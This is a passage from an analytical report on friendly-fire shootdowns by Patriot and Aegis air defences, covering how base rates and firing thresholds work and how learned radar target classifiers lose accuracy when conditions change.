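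The Defense Science Board found "often insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure" across the friendly-fire incidents as a group. It had some information, since its list of briefings includes one on data sources for these incidents and a further assessment of the F/A-18 case in March 2004. Its full report is classified, so the Army may know more about the F/A-18 case than it has published.

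### Who launched the missiles

The accounts also disagree about whether a person approved the launch. Hawley, like ARI, describes an unintended launch, which began when the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers off standby in preparation. The director either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. Riggs describes the same order and result.

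The Center for Naval Analyses report, as quoted by Brookings, says the operator approved a recommendation to fire "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". The report may be counting the order to ready the launchers as approval. If not, it conflicts with Hawley's account on whether the operator agreed to fire, and the two accounts suggest different remedies. Hawley's suggests a control that cannot launch a missile when an officer means only to ready the launchers, while the report's suggests having operators check the evidence before they approve a launch.

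The Army's board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it found enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight. In his view, the crew never knew for certain that it had engaged an F/A-18, because it had fired at what the system presented as a ballistic missile.

Each setting was explicit and someone had chosen it, but published accounts written up to 16 years later disagree on whether anyone decided to fire. This disagreement casts some doubt on the argument that written rules make responsibility clear.

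### Warnings before the war

An error is foreseeable if someone could have predicted it from the available evidence, and foreseen if someone did. Hawley claims that specialists in human error are very good at predicting the kinds of mistakes a system will lead to, but very weak at predicting how many there will be or when. If predicting the kind of mistake is enough, people had foreseen most of what went wrong with Patriot in 2003.

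Operational tests had revealed Patriot's misclassifications, and close calls with friendly aircraft had been reported as early as the 1991 Gulf War. Identification was also a known weakness. According to an Army lessons-learned briefing that Government Executive obtained after the invasion, past exercises and tests in the region had positively identified too few aircraft. Transponders had jammed because they received too many challenges. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, said that joint tests had found communication problems in identifying aircraft since the early 1990s. In 1995 he had reported that weapon systems used different message formats and algorithms for matching tracks.

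The false tracks had also appeared before the invasion. According to an internal Army report quoted by Riggs, a Patriot unit in Jordan had seen them, but nobody told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. The report concludes that sharing the experience could have reduced the problem. In Kuwait, Riggs's team watched a Raytheon employee burst into a command post shouting "Don't shoot!" at soldiers looking at a ballistic missile symbol. The soldiers said they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. An officer there wrote daily reports about the false tracks and said the reports went to higher command.

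White's father, a former Air Force pilot, told Riggs that the only warning his son's squadron received was news that a Patriot had shot down the Tornado. The people who knew about the false tracks were in Army units and at the contractor, while those most at risk were flying for the Navy and the Air Force.

These warnings came from tests and from incidents in the field. There is no record of anyone predicting either shootdown from Patriot's criteria, although the Tornado's could have been predicted that way. Testers could have gotten the same kind of warning from a learned classifier by flying jets past it and checking the labels. Written criteria would also have let a planner check an untested route, provided the planner had both the criteria and the route.

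### What the Army changed

The Army's lessons-learned briefing recommended manual operation and stated that "every effort must be made to avoid autonomous fire units". Later Army doctrine adopted this recommendation in part. According to a manual that Brookings cites, crews may now engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode "to reduce the risk of fratricide". In this mode, a person decides whether and when to fire. Crews may use either mode against ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, and they typically use automatic.

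This restriction by itself would not have protected the aircraft lost in 2003. It depends on the class Patriot assigns, and Patriot's crews saw the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, both of which Patriot may still fire on automatically. The restriction protects a jet that Patriot correctly classifies as a jet but wrongly identifies as hostile.

Other changes are more relevant to the 2003 errors. Hawley reports that the Army added oversight to the chain of command for engagements, trained on similar incidents and taught operators to question the system's labels. In 2017 the Air Force still held the authority to approve Patriot launches. Yet similar incidents were still occurring in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script.

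### USS Gettysburg

In the Red Sea on the night of 21 to 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. The crew of the first jet saw the missile turn towards them, ejected before it hit, and survived. The second missile missed another jet by about 100 feet, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). The Navy published its 152-page investigation in December 2025, with many of the conclusions blacked out.

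The ship's screens showed the jets as "unknown", but its crew believed they were anti-ship cruise missiles like those the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, had been firing at the strike group. As far as the published findings show, the crew, rather than an Aegis rule, classified the jets as missiles. They did so partly because the evidence that should have marked the jets as friendly had not reached them.

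TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's IFF intermittently displayed out-of-date information, failed to show replies in Mode 5, a newer encrypted mode, and failed to match IFF data with the radar tracks that ships share. Link 16, the data link that ships and aircraft use to exchange their positions, had also been unreliable. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Link 16 was down for about three hours that evening, and that the crew wrongly believed both systems were working when they fired.

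Several other things went wrong at about the same time. A helicopter landing had reduced the coverage of the ship's main radar, and the radar aircraft overhead had a fault. A new watch had just taken over without learning of the IFF malfunction. Observers on the ship thought all friendly aircraft had already landed. Even so, the investigators found "multiple data points" that should have identified the jets as friendly (The Washington Times, 2025), and they judged the captain's decision to fire imprudent.

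The case shows an ambiguity in any rule that uses IFF. The invented rule's third condition is "no IFF reply", but the software can test only whether it has linked a reply to the aircraft's track. The aircraft may have stayed silent, as the Tornado probably did. The ship may have failed to receive the reply, or its software may have received the reply but not attached it to the right track. The rule gives the same result in each case, so an investigator needs other evidence to find out which happened.

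Navy officers told reporters that the IFF software problem existed "across the board", not just on the Gettysburg or other cruisers. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million to correct Aegis deficiencies. None of this appears in the official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025). It attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the strike group, so someone who read only the summary would conclude that people were entirely at fault.

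The sailors had known for weeks that the IFF and the data link were failing, and the strike group had left the IFF faults largely unaddressed. Nobody seems to have recognised until after the shootdown that other ships had the same software defect. *Aegis Modernization Program*, a report by the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), describes performance problems in both Aegis and the network for sharing radar tracks, found during tracking exercises in March 2025 with another cruiser of the Gettysburg's class. The report doesn't connect those problems with the Gettysburg. The office expects testing of that generation of the Aegis software to finish in the 2027 fiscal year.

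### What investigators need besides the rules

The Tornado inquiry had the classification criteria and a recording of the flight, so it could compare the two. For the F/A-18, the Army had the criteria but no recording of the track, so it could not tell which measurements the system had applied them to. Readable rules therefore make errors easier to trace, but only when a recording survives.

To replay an error, engineers need the measurements the software received, the version that was running and the settings at the time, including the engagement mode, the launchers' status and the loaded IFF codes. They also need a timed record of what operators saw and ordered. Such a record might have shown whether anyone approved the launch on 2 April.

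Recording tracks takes little storage. For example, a hypothetical battery that follows 100 tracks and saves 20 eight-byte numbers for each of them every second would produce about 1.4 gigabytes a day. To find out why a radar created a false track, engineers also need the echoes from before the track formed, which take more storage. A network that classifies targets from micro-Doppler pictures would need larger records too. Saving 80,000 four-byte values for each of the 100 tracks every three seconds would produce about 900 gigabytes a day, which is still practical. With those records and the same fixed weights, engineers could reproduce a network's wrong label as reliably as a rule's, but would find it harder to tell which measurement caused it.

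Recorders also have to work, and someone has to be responsible for acting when they or the IFF break down. Reports of odd behaviour need to reach other units with the same software. The report from Jordan did not. Investigators need permission to see the evidence. The Ministry of Defence acknowledged that it could not have gained such an accurate picture of the Tornado's loss without the U.S. Army's help. An ally without that help would have had the wreckage and the flight recorder, but not the secret criteria needed to interpret them.

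## What heavy friendly traffic demands of any classifier

Good records help investigators after a shootdown, but pilots need such mistakes to be rare. How rare they must be depends on how many friendly aircraft are flying for each enemy missile. In the 2003 war, friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles so heavily that if a classifier had raised one false alarm per thousand flights, most of its alarms would have been false. This is true whether the classifier uses written rules or a network.

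### Friendly flights and enemy missiles in 2003

In 2003, the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties (single flights by single aircraft), and there were nine ballistic-missile engagements. That is nearly 4,600 friendly flights for each missile, which the Defense Science Board rounds to 4,000 to 1. The coalition had up to 62 Patriot fire units, or batteries, 40 of them American.

If every Patriot unit had observed every sortie once, there would have been about 2.5 million opportunities to misclassify a friendly aircraft as a missile. The true number is unknown because many sorties never came near a battery and others passed several, but the Board puts possible observations in the millions. It warns that at this scale "even very-low-probability failures could result in regrettable fratricide incidents".

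Patriot also had no assigned role against aircraft in that war. Its job was to stop ballistic missiles and defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, so the right response to almost everything on its screens was to do nothing. Pilots also had trouble telling friend from enemy. In a third friendly-fire incident, a U.S. aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy missile system.

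### How many alarms are right

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a track is a threat once the classifier has raised an alarm. Let T mean that the track is a threat and A that the classifier raises an alarm, and read P(T | A) as the probability of T given A. The probability that both are true can be written in two ways:

P(A) × P(T | A) = P(T) × P(A | T).

Dividing both sides by P(A) gives the rule. Alarms come from threats and from friendly tracks, so P(A) is the sum of the two. If b is the base rate (the share of all tracks that are threats), d the share of threats the classifier detects and f its false-alarm rate, then

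share of alarms that are right = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b)).

With the traffic of 2003, a classifier that detects 99% of missiles and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of friendly sorties would raise about 9 true alarms and 41 false ones, so only 18% of its alarms would be right. The table shows the results for other false-alarm rates, with detection still at 99%.

| False-alarm rate per sortie | False alarms in 41,000 sorties | Share of alarms that are right |
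|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 68% |
| 1 in 41,000 | 1 | 90% |
| 1 in 450,000 | 0.09 | 99% |

Better detection hardly raises the share of alarms that are correct. A classifier that caught every missile but kept the 0.1% false-alarm rate would still be right in only 18% of its alarms. The number of sorties within range of a battery matters much more. If only a tenth of the sorties came within range, the same classifier would raise 4 false alarms, and 68% of its alarms would be correct.

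Patriot did far better than the classifier in this example. Hawley counts 11 engagements by U.S. units, nine of missiles and two of friendly aircraft, so 18% of the engagements were mistakes. (The example's 18% is the share of alarms that were right, and the match is a coincidence.) Two mistakes in 41,000 sorties is a low rate by most standards, but the Army found the resulting share of mistaken engagements unacceptable. To reduce that share to 1% with only nine real missiles, Patriot would have needed a rate of about one mistake in 450,000 sorties.

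### Combining flight path and IFF

A classifier doesn't have to reach a false-alarm rate of 1 in 41,000 using flight path alone. Suppose flight path gives a rate of 0.1%, and the battery also requires that the track has sent no valid IFF reply. If 2% of friendly aircraft fail to reply, only 820 of the 41,000 sorties can cause a false alarm. A 0.1% rate among those gives 0.8 false alarms, and 92% of alarms are now correct.

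This works only if silent aircraft fly like all the others, but a damaged jet may lose its transponder and also dive for home. If 1% of the silent aircraft look like missiles, the battery gets 8 false alarms and only 52% of its alarms are right.

It also depends on IFF working. If half of all friendly aircraft failed to reply, the figure would be 30%, even if those aircraft flew normally. The Board wanted the Army to fix IFF and to add protections such as safe return corridors, which would give batteries another kind of evidence. A corridor helps most when the faults that stop a transponder from replying don't also take the aircraft off course.

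### When an alarm justifies firing

Even a correct probability doesn't settle whether to fire, because the two possible mistakes have different costs. Let p be the probability that the track is a threat, C_F the cost of engaging a friendly aircraft and C_M the cost of letting a threat through. Firing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_F, and holding fire has an expected cost of p × C_M. Firing is the cheaper choice when

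p > C_F / (C_F + C_M).

If shooting down a friendly aircraft and missing a threat are equally bad, the battery should fire when the probability that the target is hostile exceeds 50%. If missing a threat is 20 times as bad, perhaps because the missile would hit a crowded camp, the threshold falls to 1/21, or about 5%. In 2003 the coalition feared chemical warheads, which would have lowered the threshold further.

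A 5% threshold justifies firing on every alarm from the classifier whose alarms are right 18% of the time. The battery would shoot at 41 friendly aircraft to stop nine missiles. This is the better choice if, as assumed, letting those missiles through would be as bad as losing about 180 aircraft. But a commander would be unlikely to accept it. One reason is that the formula treats the loss of 41 aircraft as 41 times as bad as the loss of one, although an air force that kept losing jets to its own batteries would probably stop flying near them or switch them off.

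The formula also leaves out the cost of the interceptor. If each launch costs c, the threshold rises to (C_F + c) / (C_F + C_M). This cost becomes important when stocks run low. Bloomberg Government's *Sustained Iran Missile Attacks Add Pressure on US to Defend Gulf* (2026) reports that a month of Iranian attacks had consumed at least 2,400 interceptors, close to the Gulf countries' known prewar stocks.

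Self-defence changes what is at stake, because the people deciding whether to fire could themselves be killed. Suppose a mistaken launch would kill an aircrew of two, while an anti-radiation missile would kill four soldiers at the battery. Counting lives alone, the battery should fire if the probability that the target is a missile exceeds 2 / (2 + 4), or 33%. If losing the radar would also let a ballistic missile through to kill another 34 people, the threshold falls to 5%. If the soldiers could switch off the radar and take cover, they might survive without firing, which would raise the threshold, but the area they defend would be unprotected in the meantime.

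The threat is just as rare when a battery is defending itself. None of the 11 American engagements in 2003 involved a real anti-radiation missile. Even if one had attacked during the war, a classifier with 99% detection and a 0.1% false-alarm rate would have been right in about 2% of its anti-radiation alarms, which is below even the 5% threshold. The British inquiry's view that Patriot's criteria should have reflected the known Iraqi threat is partly an argument about base rates, because a battery needs much stronger evidence to identify a kind of missile that the enemy hardly ever fires.

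### Scores learned from a different mix of tracks

Engineers often train a network on similar numbers of threats and friendly tracks, so that it can't ignore the rare class. Its scores then assume that half of all tracks are threats. A score of 95% means odds of 19 to 1 under that assumption, and if the proportions change but each class looks the same as before, engineers can correct it:

corrected odds = odds from the score × (threats per friendly track in the field / threats per friendly track in training).

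At the 2003 ratio, the corrected odds are 19 × 9 / 41,000, or about 0.004. The 95% score becomes a probability of 0.4%.

The correction can be drastic. If engineers had fitted the invented missile classifier from the earlier example to equal numbers of jets and missiles, they would correct it by adding the natural logarithm of 9 / 41,000, or −8.4, to its constant of −9. For Track A, a real anti-radiation missile diving silently at 800 metres per second, the estimated probability of being a missile would fall from 98% to 1.2%. Three measurements combined in this way can't provide enough evidence to identify such rare threats, so the battery would need a better classifier or more kinds of data.

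The correction leaves the ranking of the tracks unchanged, so engineers can get the same result by raising the score at which the battery fires. At the 2003 ratio, they would have to raise it from 50% to 99.98% if missing a threat is as bad as firing on a friendly aircraft, or to 99.6% if it is 20 times as bad. This is safe only if a track scored 99.98% is really more likely to be a threat than one scored 99.6%, and testing that takes a lot of data.

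Someone also has to know the base rate, and a figure from one war can be badly wrong for the next. In the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Bloomberg Government counts almost 1,200 ballistic missiles and 4,000 Shahed drones launched at Gulf countries by 30 March. U.S. forces had flown more than 9,000 combat flights by 24 March, according to a military statement reported by the Kurdish outlet Rudaw. That is about 7.5 flights for each ballistic missile, compared with nearly 4,600 in 2003.

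The comparison is rough because it omits other air forces' flights and the Gulf countries' reports are incomplete, but even ten times as many flights would leave a huge difference. At 7.5 to 1, a 95% score from the network corresponds to a probability of about 72%. A battery still using the 2003 correction would convert the same score to 0.4% and might let the missile through.

The base rate also changes within a war. By the fourth day, Iran had launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles across the region, according to *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Launches then fell sharply, but Kuwait reported a resurgence on day 15. A battery needs the ratio of hostile to friendly traffic for the next few minutes, and a launch warning from another sensor is probably its best guide.

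A battery could try to estimate the base rate from its own alarms. If a is the share of tracks that set off an alarm, then

b = (a − f) / (d − f).

In the 2003 example, however, the number of false alarms would typically vary by about six either way by chance, and the battery is trying to count only nine missiles. The estimate is also wrong if the false-alarm rate in the field differs from the rate in testing.

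Written rules also need adjusting for how rare threats are. A fixed rule produces no score to correct, but its writers can require stronger evidence when threats are rare. Patriot does this crudely with its three sets of points. Crews can see which set is active, but the console doesn't show the proportion of threats in a network's training data unless somebody has recorded it and built in the correction.

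### Proving that errors are rare

Testers who want to show that a classifier meets a limit of 1 in 41,000 need an enormous number of friendly flights. If the true false-alarm rate is r, the chance of seeing no false alarm in n independent passes is (1 − r)^n, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is small. This chance drops to 5% when rn is about 3. After n passes without an error, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below

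3 / n.

By the rule of three, testers would need about 123,000 error-free passes to show with 95% confidence that a classifier's error rate is below 1 in 41,000. That is three times as many flights as the coalition made in the 2003 war. At 100 flights a day, the test would take more than three years. If the classifier made a single mistake, testers would need about 194,000 passes in total to support the same claim.

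The war involved too few sorties to measure precisely how often Patriot shoots down friendly aircraft. Even if every sortie had been an independent trial, two losses in 41,000 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 170,000 to 1 in 5,700.

Recordings of ordinary air traffic are much cheaper than test flights, and a busy radar could collect 123,000 of them fairly quickly. Testers can label most of these tracks from the aircraft's transponder replies. But aircraft that don't reply are hard to label and may drop out of the collection, although they are the ones most at risk. Peacetime traffic also includes few battle-damaged jets returning at high speed from a strike.

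Testers can't reach the number by counting repeated looks at the same aircraft. Suppose a radar scores each passing jet 100 times. After 1,230 flights it has 123,000 scores, but those from one flight share an aircraft, a transponder, a route and the weather. If the transponder is dead at the first look, it is probably still dead at the hundredth. A standard approximation for the number of independent trials is

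effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where m is the number of looks per flight and ρ is how strongly errors within a flight go together, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. With ρ at 0.5, the 123,000 scores are worth about 2,400 independent ones. A test without errors can't show what ρ is, because testers have no errors to compare, so the cautious choice is to count each flight once.

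If 60 batteries running the same program watch the same jet and all label it correctly, testers learn little more than they would from one, because the same measurements produce the same label. Differences in position and equipment make the tests slightly more independent. In combat, agreement from a second battery running the same program is weak confirmation, because whatever misled the first may have misled the second. A battery with a different classifier would provide a better check, unless both classifiers depend on the same faulty IFF data.

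Reading a rule doesn't show how often friendly pilots will trigger it in a war. Measuring that takes as much data as measuring a neural network's error rate.

Hard limits around a network can greatly reduce both the accuracy it needs and the testing required to show it. In the earlier guarded design, 4 of 10,000 friendly tracks, or 1 in 2,500, met all the conditions for engagement. The network could mislabel as many as 1 in 16 of those 4-in-10,000 tracks and still reach an overall error rate of 1 in 41,000. By the rule of three, about 50 error-free passes would be enough to show this, if each pass had a jet diving silently at the battery from outside the corridor. A test range could fly them in weeks, though 50 repetitions of one dive would not be independent.

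The remaining risk is that the guard lets in more friendly aircraft than planners expected. If the battery's IFF interrogator failed, 200 of the 10,000 tracks would meet its conditions. If the network still mislabelled 1 in 16 of those, the overall rate would be about 1 in 800, or 50 false alarms in traffic like that of 2003. Testers would therefore have to check how often the IFF and the corridor fail in wartime as carefully as they check the network.

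### Friendly-fire losses in the 2026 Iran war

Friendly fire destroyed three of the four F-15E fighters that the United States had lost in the Iran war by early October 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026). All three went down over Kuwait on the morning of 2 March, and their six crew members survived. U.S. Central Command reported in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking at the time and that the cause was under investigation.

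According to press reports summarised by Air Data News, the suspected Kuwaiti fighter was an F/A-18 and may have fired three missiles while Kuwaiti F/A-18s were defending against drones. Air & Space Forces Magazine could not establish whether the American jets had their IFF switched on. A former U.S. Air Force pilot told the magazine that a missing friendly reply does not justify an attack, and that a pilot who gets no reply should identify the aircraft by eye. The Congressional Research Service's October list gives no cause. According to Air Force Times, the Service works from open sources and does not have access to classified damage assessments.

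Real threats were common over Kuwait that week. Arab Times' *Kuwait Intercepts 97 Iranian Ballistic Missiles and 283 Drones* (2026) gives the Kuwaiti defence ministry's count up to the day before the shootdown, when an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port. When a high share of targets are threats, each alarm is more likely to be correct, but friendly pilots are no safer. The expected number of friendly aircraft engaged is still the false-alarm rate multiplied by the number of friendly flights. Each friendly pilot may even be in more danger, because Bayes' rule justifies firing on weaker evidence when threats are common. Whether the Kuwaiti pilot reasoned this way is unknown. If one pilot fired all three missiles, the losses probably count as one mistake statistically, since whatever caused the first shot may have caused the others.

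A U.S. F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, just after Iranian forces had launched drones and missiles at shipping and American forces in the area. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) quotes CENTCOM's preliminary finding that the pilot ejected "due to incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". The pilot survived, and it is unclear whether anything hit the jet. CENTCOM's full investigation continues.

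None of these accounts attributes the losses in Kuwait or the loss of the F-16 to a rule-based or learned classifier. The F-16 case, and probably the Kuwaiti one, involved one aircraft targeting another, so they are at most indirect evidence about the software in a ground battery.

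## How much learned target classifiers lose when conditions change

A low false-alarm rate in testing protects pilots only if the classifier makes mistakes about as often in the field. Learned classifiers often make many more mistakes there. Most published measurements of this increase come from radar images of ground vehicles, because few recordings of military aircraft are public. In those experiments, the best networks' accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points when the radar frequency changed, and could fall by more than 70 when the surroundings changed.

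### Near-perfect scores on MSTAR

MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) is a public set of radar images of military vehicles that two US defence research agencies released in the 1990s. The images come from an aircraft carrying synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds a picture of the ground from echoes gathered along a flight path. Engineers have used MSTAR ever since to test automatic target recognition, the machine classification of objects in radar or camera data. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) estimate in *ATRNet-STAR* that more than half of studies on recognising targets in SAR images still rely on it.

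These studies sort their tests by operating conditions, meaning the sensor, the target and the surroundings. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) describes the standard condition. A classifier learns from 3,671 images of ten vehicle types, taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees, then labels 3,203 images taken at 15 degrees. Neural networks label about 99% of these correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

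Extended operating conditions differ more from training than standard ones do. The radar may look down more steeply, the tank may be another variant of the same type, or its turret may point in another direction (articulation). Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020), in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, compared methods under standard and extended conditions and criticised MSTAR, whose public images lack some vehicle types at the steeper angles. Researchers have therefore made harder tests artificially, for example by blanking out part of an image to imitate an obstacle. Liu and colleagues found that this looks different from a real obstacle.

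The standard test is easy partly because a two-degree change in angle makes little difference to a radar image. A vehicle 2 metres high casts a radar shadow 2 / tan(angle) metres long, which is 6.5 metres at 17 degrees and 7.5 metres at 15, but only 3.5 metres at 30. The ground around the vehicles is a more serious problem.

### Learning the field instead of the vehicle

Grass and soil also return radar echoes, which engineers call clutter. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) notes that MSTAR's images of one vehicle type often share the same background. A network can therefore learn to recognise the background clutter instead of the vehicle.

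A hypothetical example shows why training favours reliance on the background. Suppose a network has two clues to whether a vehicle is a tank or a truck. The vehicle's own echo gives the right answer in 90% of the training images. The field gives it in 99%, because nearly all the tanks stood in one field and nearly all the trucks in another. If the clues are independent, the best weights are the logarithms of their odds, ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.2 for the vehicle and ln(0.99 / 0.01) = 4.6 for the field. The network therefore follows the field whenever the two disagree, and scores 99% on any test from the same two fields. In a new place, where the ground is equally likely to look like either field whichever vehicle is on it, the network is right only half the time, while the vehicle's echo alone would still be right 90% of the time.

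Shaya credits Schumacher and colleagues with warning in 2004 and 2005 that several methods scored well on MSTAR by exploiting clutter that the training and test images shared. A later network given only the clutter labelled over 40% of the vehicles correctly. Belloni and colleagues erased the clutter from a trained classifier's test images, and its accuracy fell from 98% to 33%, almost as far as when they masked the vehicle (27%). When Geng and colleagues swapped the clutter in the test images, accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%.

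Shaya repeated the experiment with a modern network, ConvNeXt, blanking out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128 by 128 image in both training and testing. Only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide remained, yet the network named the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time. It scored 99.1% with whole images and 98.5% with only the central 64 by 64 pixels. The vehicle and the ground next to it were therefore enough for a high score, but the 99.1% does not show which clues the network used. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) explains that the standard test hides the problem because relying on the clutter barely reduces a network's accuracy when the test images have the same clutter.

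Each radar site has its own noise and interference. If every recording of a missile came from one test range and every recording of a jet came from one airbase, a classifier could learn to tell the sites apart instead of the targets.

### New scenes, angles and frequency bands

Liu and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology built ATRNet-STAR to replace MSTAR. They spent nearly two years on it, using drone-mounted radars to image 40 models of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. They report 194,324 images, but Shaya points out that this counts each image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems.

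Liu and colleagues tested ten learned classifiers. The table shows the results for ConvNeXt and for SARATR-X, which its developers first trained on other radar images, and the best result from any of the ten. Random guessing would be right 2.5% of the time.

| Training images | Test images | ConvNeXt | SARATR-X | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 70% of all images | The other 30% | 96.0% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
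| X band (9.6 GHz) | Ku band (14.6 GHz) | 88.4% | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| One polarisation | Three other polarisations | 83.1% | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| Radar looking down at 15° | 30° | 63.2% | 58.1% | 63.2% |
| Same | 45° | 45.1% | 41.2% | 45.1% |
| Same | 60° | 21.3% | 20.5% | 21.3% |
| Vehicles seen from a 60° sector | The other 300° | 21.1% | 26.4% | 29.0% |
| Open sand and soil | City, factory and woodland | 16.5% | 19.5% | 33.6% |

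Comparing the other rows with the first somewhat overstates the losses, because the first row's networks trained on 68,091 images and the others on between about 18,600 and 27,700. In a separate test with no change of conditions, ConvNeXt learned 50 vehicle types from 18,071 images and scored 81.6%. Smaller training sets could therefore explain much of the apparent loss from a new band or polarisation, but not a fall to 20%. The random split also raises the scores in the first row, because it can put nearly identical views of one vehicle in both the training and the test set.

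The sector test is the most relevant to aircraft, since a battery might have many recordings of jets flying towards it and few of jets crossing. SARATR-X scored 46.7% on views between 300 and 360 degrees but 12.3% on views between 240 and 300. It probably did better on the first range because a vehicle's left and right sides are much alike, so those views mirror the training views from 0 to 60 degrees.

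Liu and colleagues found no good method for handling new scenes and angles. The classifier that did best in new scenes, HDANet, also learns to mark the vehicle's outline, which may help it ignore the ground. It scored only 89.1% in the test where conditions did not change, so anyone choosing a network by that score would have rejected it.

ATRNet-STAR leaves out many conditions that matter in war. Its vehicles were civilian and parked, and the drones flew in dry weather with light wind, mostly at night.

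### How much of the loss comes from the background

Shaya repeated the change-of-scene test and varied which part of each image the network received. The vehicle-only images keep an 80-pixel-wide square around the vehicle, and the background-only images blank out that square.

| What the network saw | Accuracy in the training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
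| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

Removing the background raised accuracy in new scenes by 8 points, so the background was causing some of the errors there. But the vehicle-only network still lost about 64 points. One reason may be that vehicles look different in a city, where buildings block part of the radar beam, and under trees, where the trees' echoes overlap the vehicles'. Another may be that the square still includes a lot of ground. The typical vehicle fits in a box 45 pixels wide, which covers less than a third of the square's area. Cutting out each vehicle along its outline would better show how much of the loss is due to background.

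Foundation models, which many engineers hope will help, are large networks that learn general features from a great many images before being trained for a particular task. One of them, SARATR-X, learned from about 180,000 radar images by filling in hidden patches. Shaya found that it relied on the background more than ConvNeXt, which had been pretrained on photographs. The two were equally accurate on whole images, but with the vehicles removed, SARATR-X scored 79.2% on MSTAR, about 6 points more than ConvNeXt. Filling in hidden patches may teach a network a lot about the texture of the ground, but Shaya has not tested this explanation.

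In Shaya's tests on new scenes, SARATR-X scored 16.8%, 6 points less than ConvNeXt, while Liu and colleagues found SARATR-X 3 points better than ConvNeXt. The ranking seems to depend on details of training, but accuracy fell sharply in both experiments. SARATR-X was the only foundation model Shaya tested, so a different one might do better.

Other methods are designed to make a network's internal features similar in old and new conditions. The 2025 survey *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* warns that differences between sensors, resolutions and viewing angles make this difficult and can make different targets look more alike.

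### Viewing angle and gaps in the library

A larger training set often covers more angles, so it can be unclear whether the extra images or the extra angles improve accuracy. Shaya separated the two by giving every network 230 images of each vehicle type, however many angles they came from. Networks trained on a single angle were right 83% to 89% of the time at that angle. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees.

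Adding angles without adding images did not help. A network trained only on images from 30 degrees scored 71.0% at 45 degrees, while one trained on images from 15, 30 and 60 degrees scored 66.6%, because it had fewer images from 30 degrees, the angle that mattered most. More images might change this. Liu and colleagues trained ConvNeXt on about three times as many images taken at 15 degrees. Their network scored about 9 points more than Shaya's at 30 degrees but slightly less at 60, which suggests that extra images help mainly when the test angle is close to the training angle. This comparison is rough because the two training procedures differed.

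Networks did worst on test images taken with the radar looking down at 60 degrees. Shaya suggests that this is because shadows and other features change fastest at steep angles. But shadow length changes less at steep angles. The shadow of a 2-metre vehicle shortens by 4 metres between 15 and 30 degrees, and by less than 1 metre between 45 and 60. If Shaya's explanation is right, the fast change must be in the strong echoes from the vehicle itself.

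In practice, a reference library is missing a few targets at some angles. Shaya imitated this by training networks on images from two angles but withholding 10 of the 40 vehicle types at one of them. When the angles were 45 degrees apart, the networks recognised the withheld vehicles 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when no vehicle had training images at that angle. Completing the library for the other vehicles therefore made the missing ones harder to recognise. The networks labelled 89.5% of the missing vehicles' images as one of the 30 vehicles they had seen at that angle, apparently because they had learned that any image from that angle must show one of those 30. When the angles were 15 degrees apart, recognition fell only from 71.0% to 68.6%.

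A battery could face the same problem with a new enemy missile. If its library held recordings of friendly jets from every direction but of the missile from only a few, a network might classify the missile as a jet when it came from another direction. An ally's aircraft with few recordings could also be classified as hostile. Testers might not notice these errors, because in Shaya's experiment accuracy on the well-recorded vehicles stayed between 69% and 86%. Since the radar's angle is always known, Shaya proposes that software check how far each candidate's nearest recording is from that angle and pass the image to an analyst if the gap is large.

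### Training on simulated targets

Armed forces can rarely fly an enemy's missile past their own radar, so they may have to train classifiers on simulated echoes. Engineers build a three-dimensional model of the target, and software calculates how radar waves would bounce off it. The classifier's accuracy depends heavily on how well the model matches the real target.

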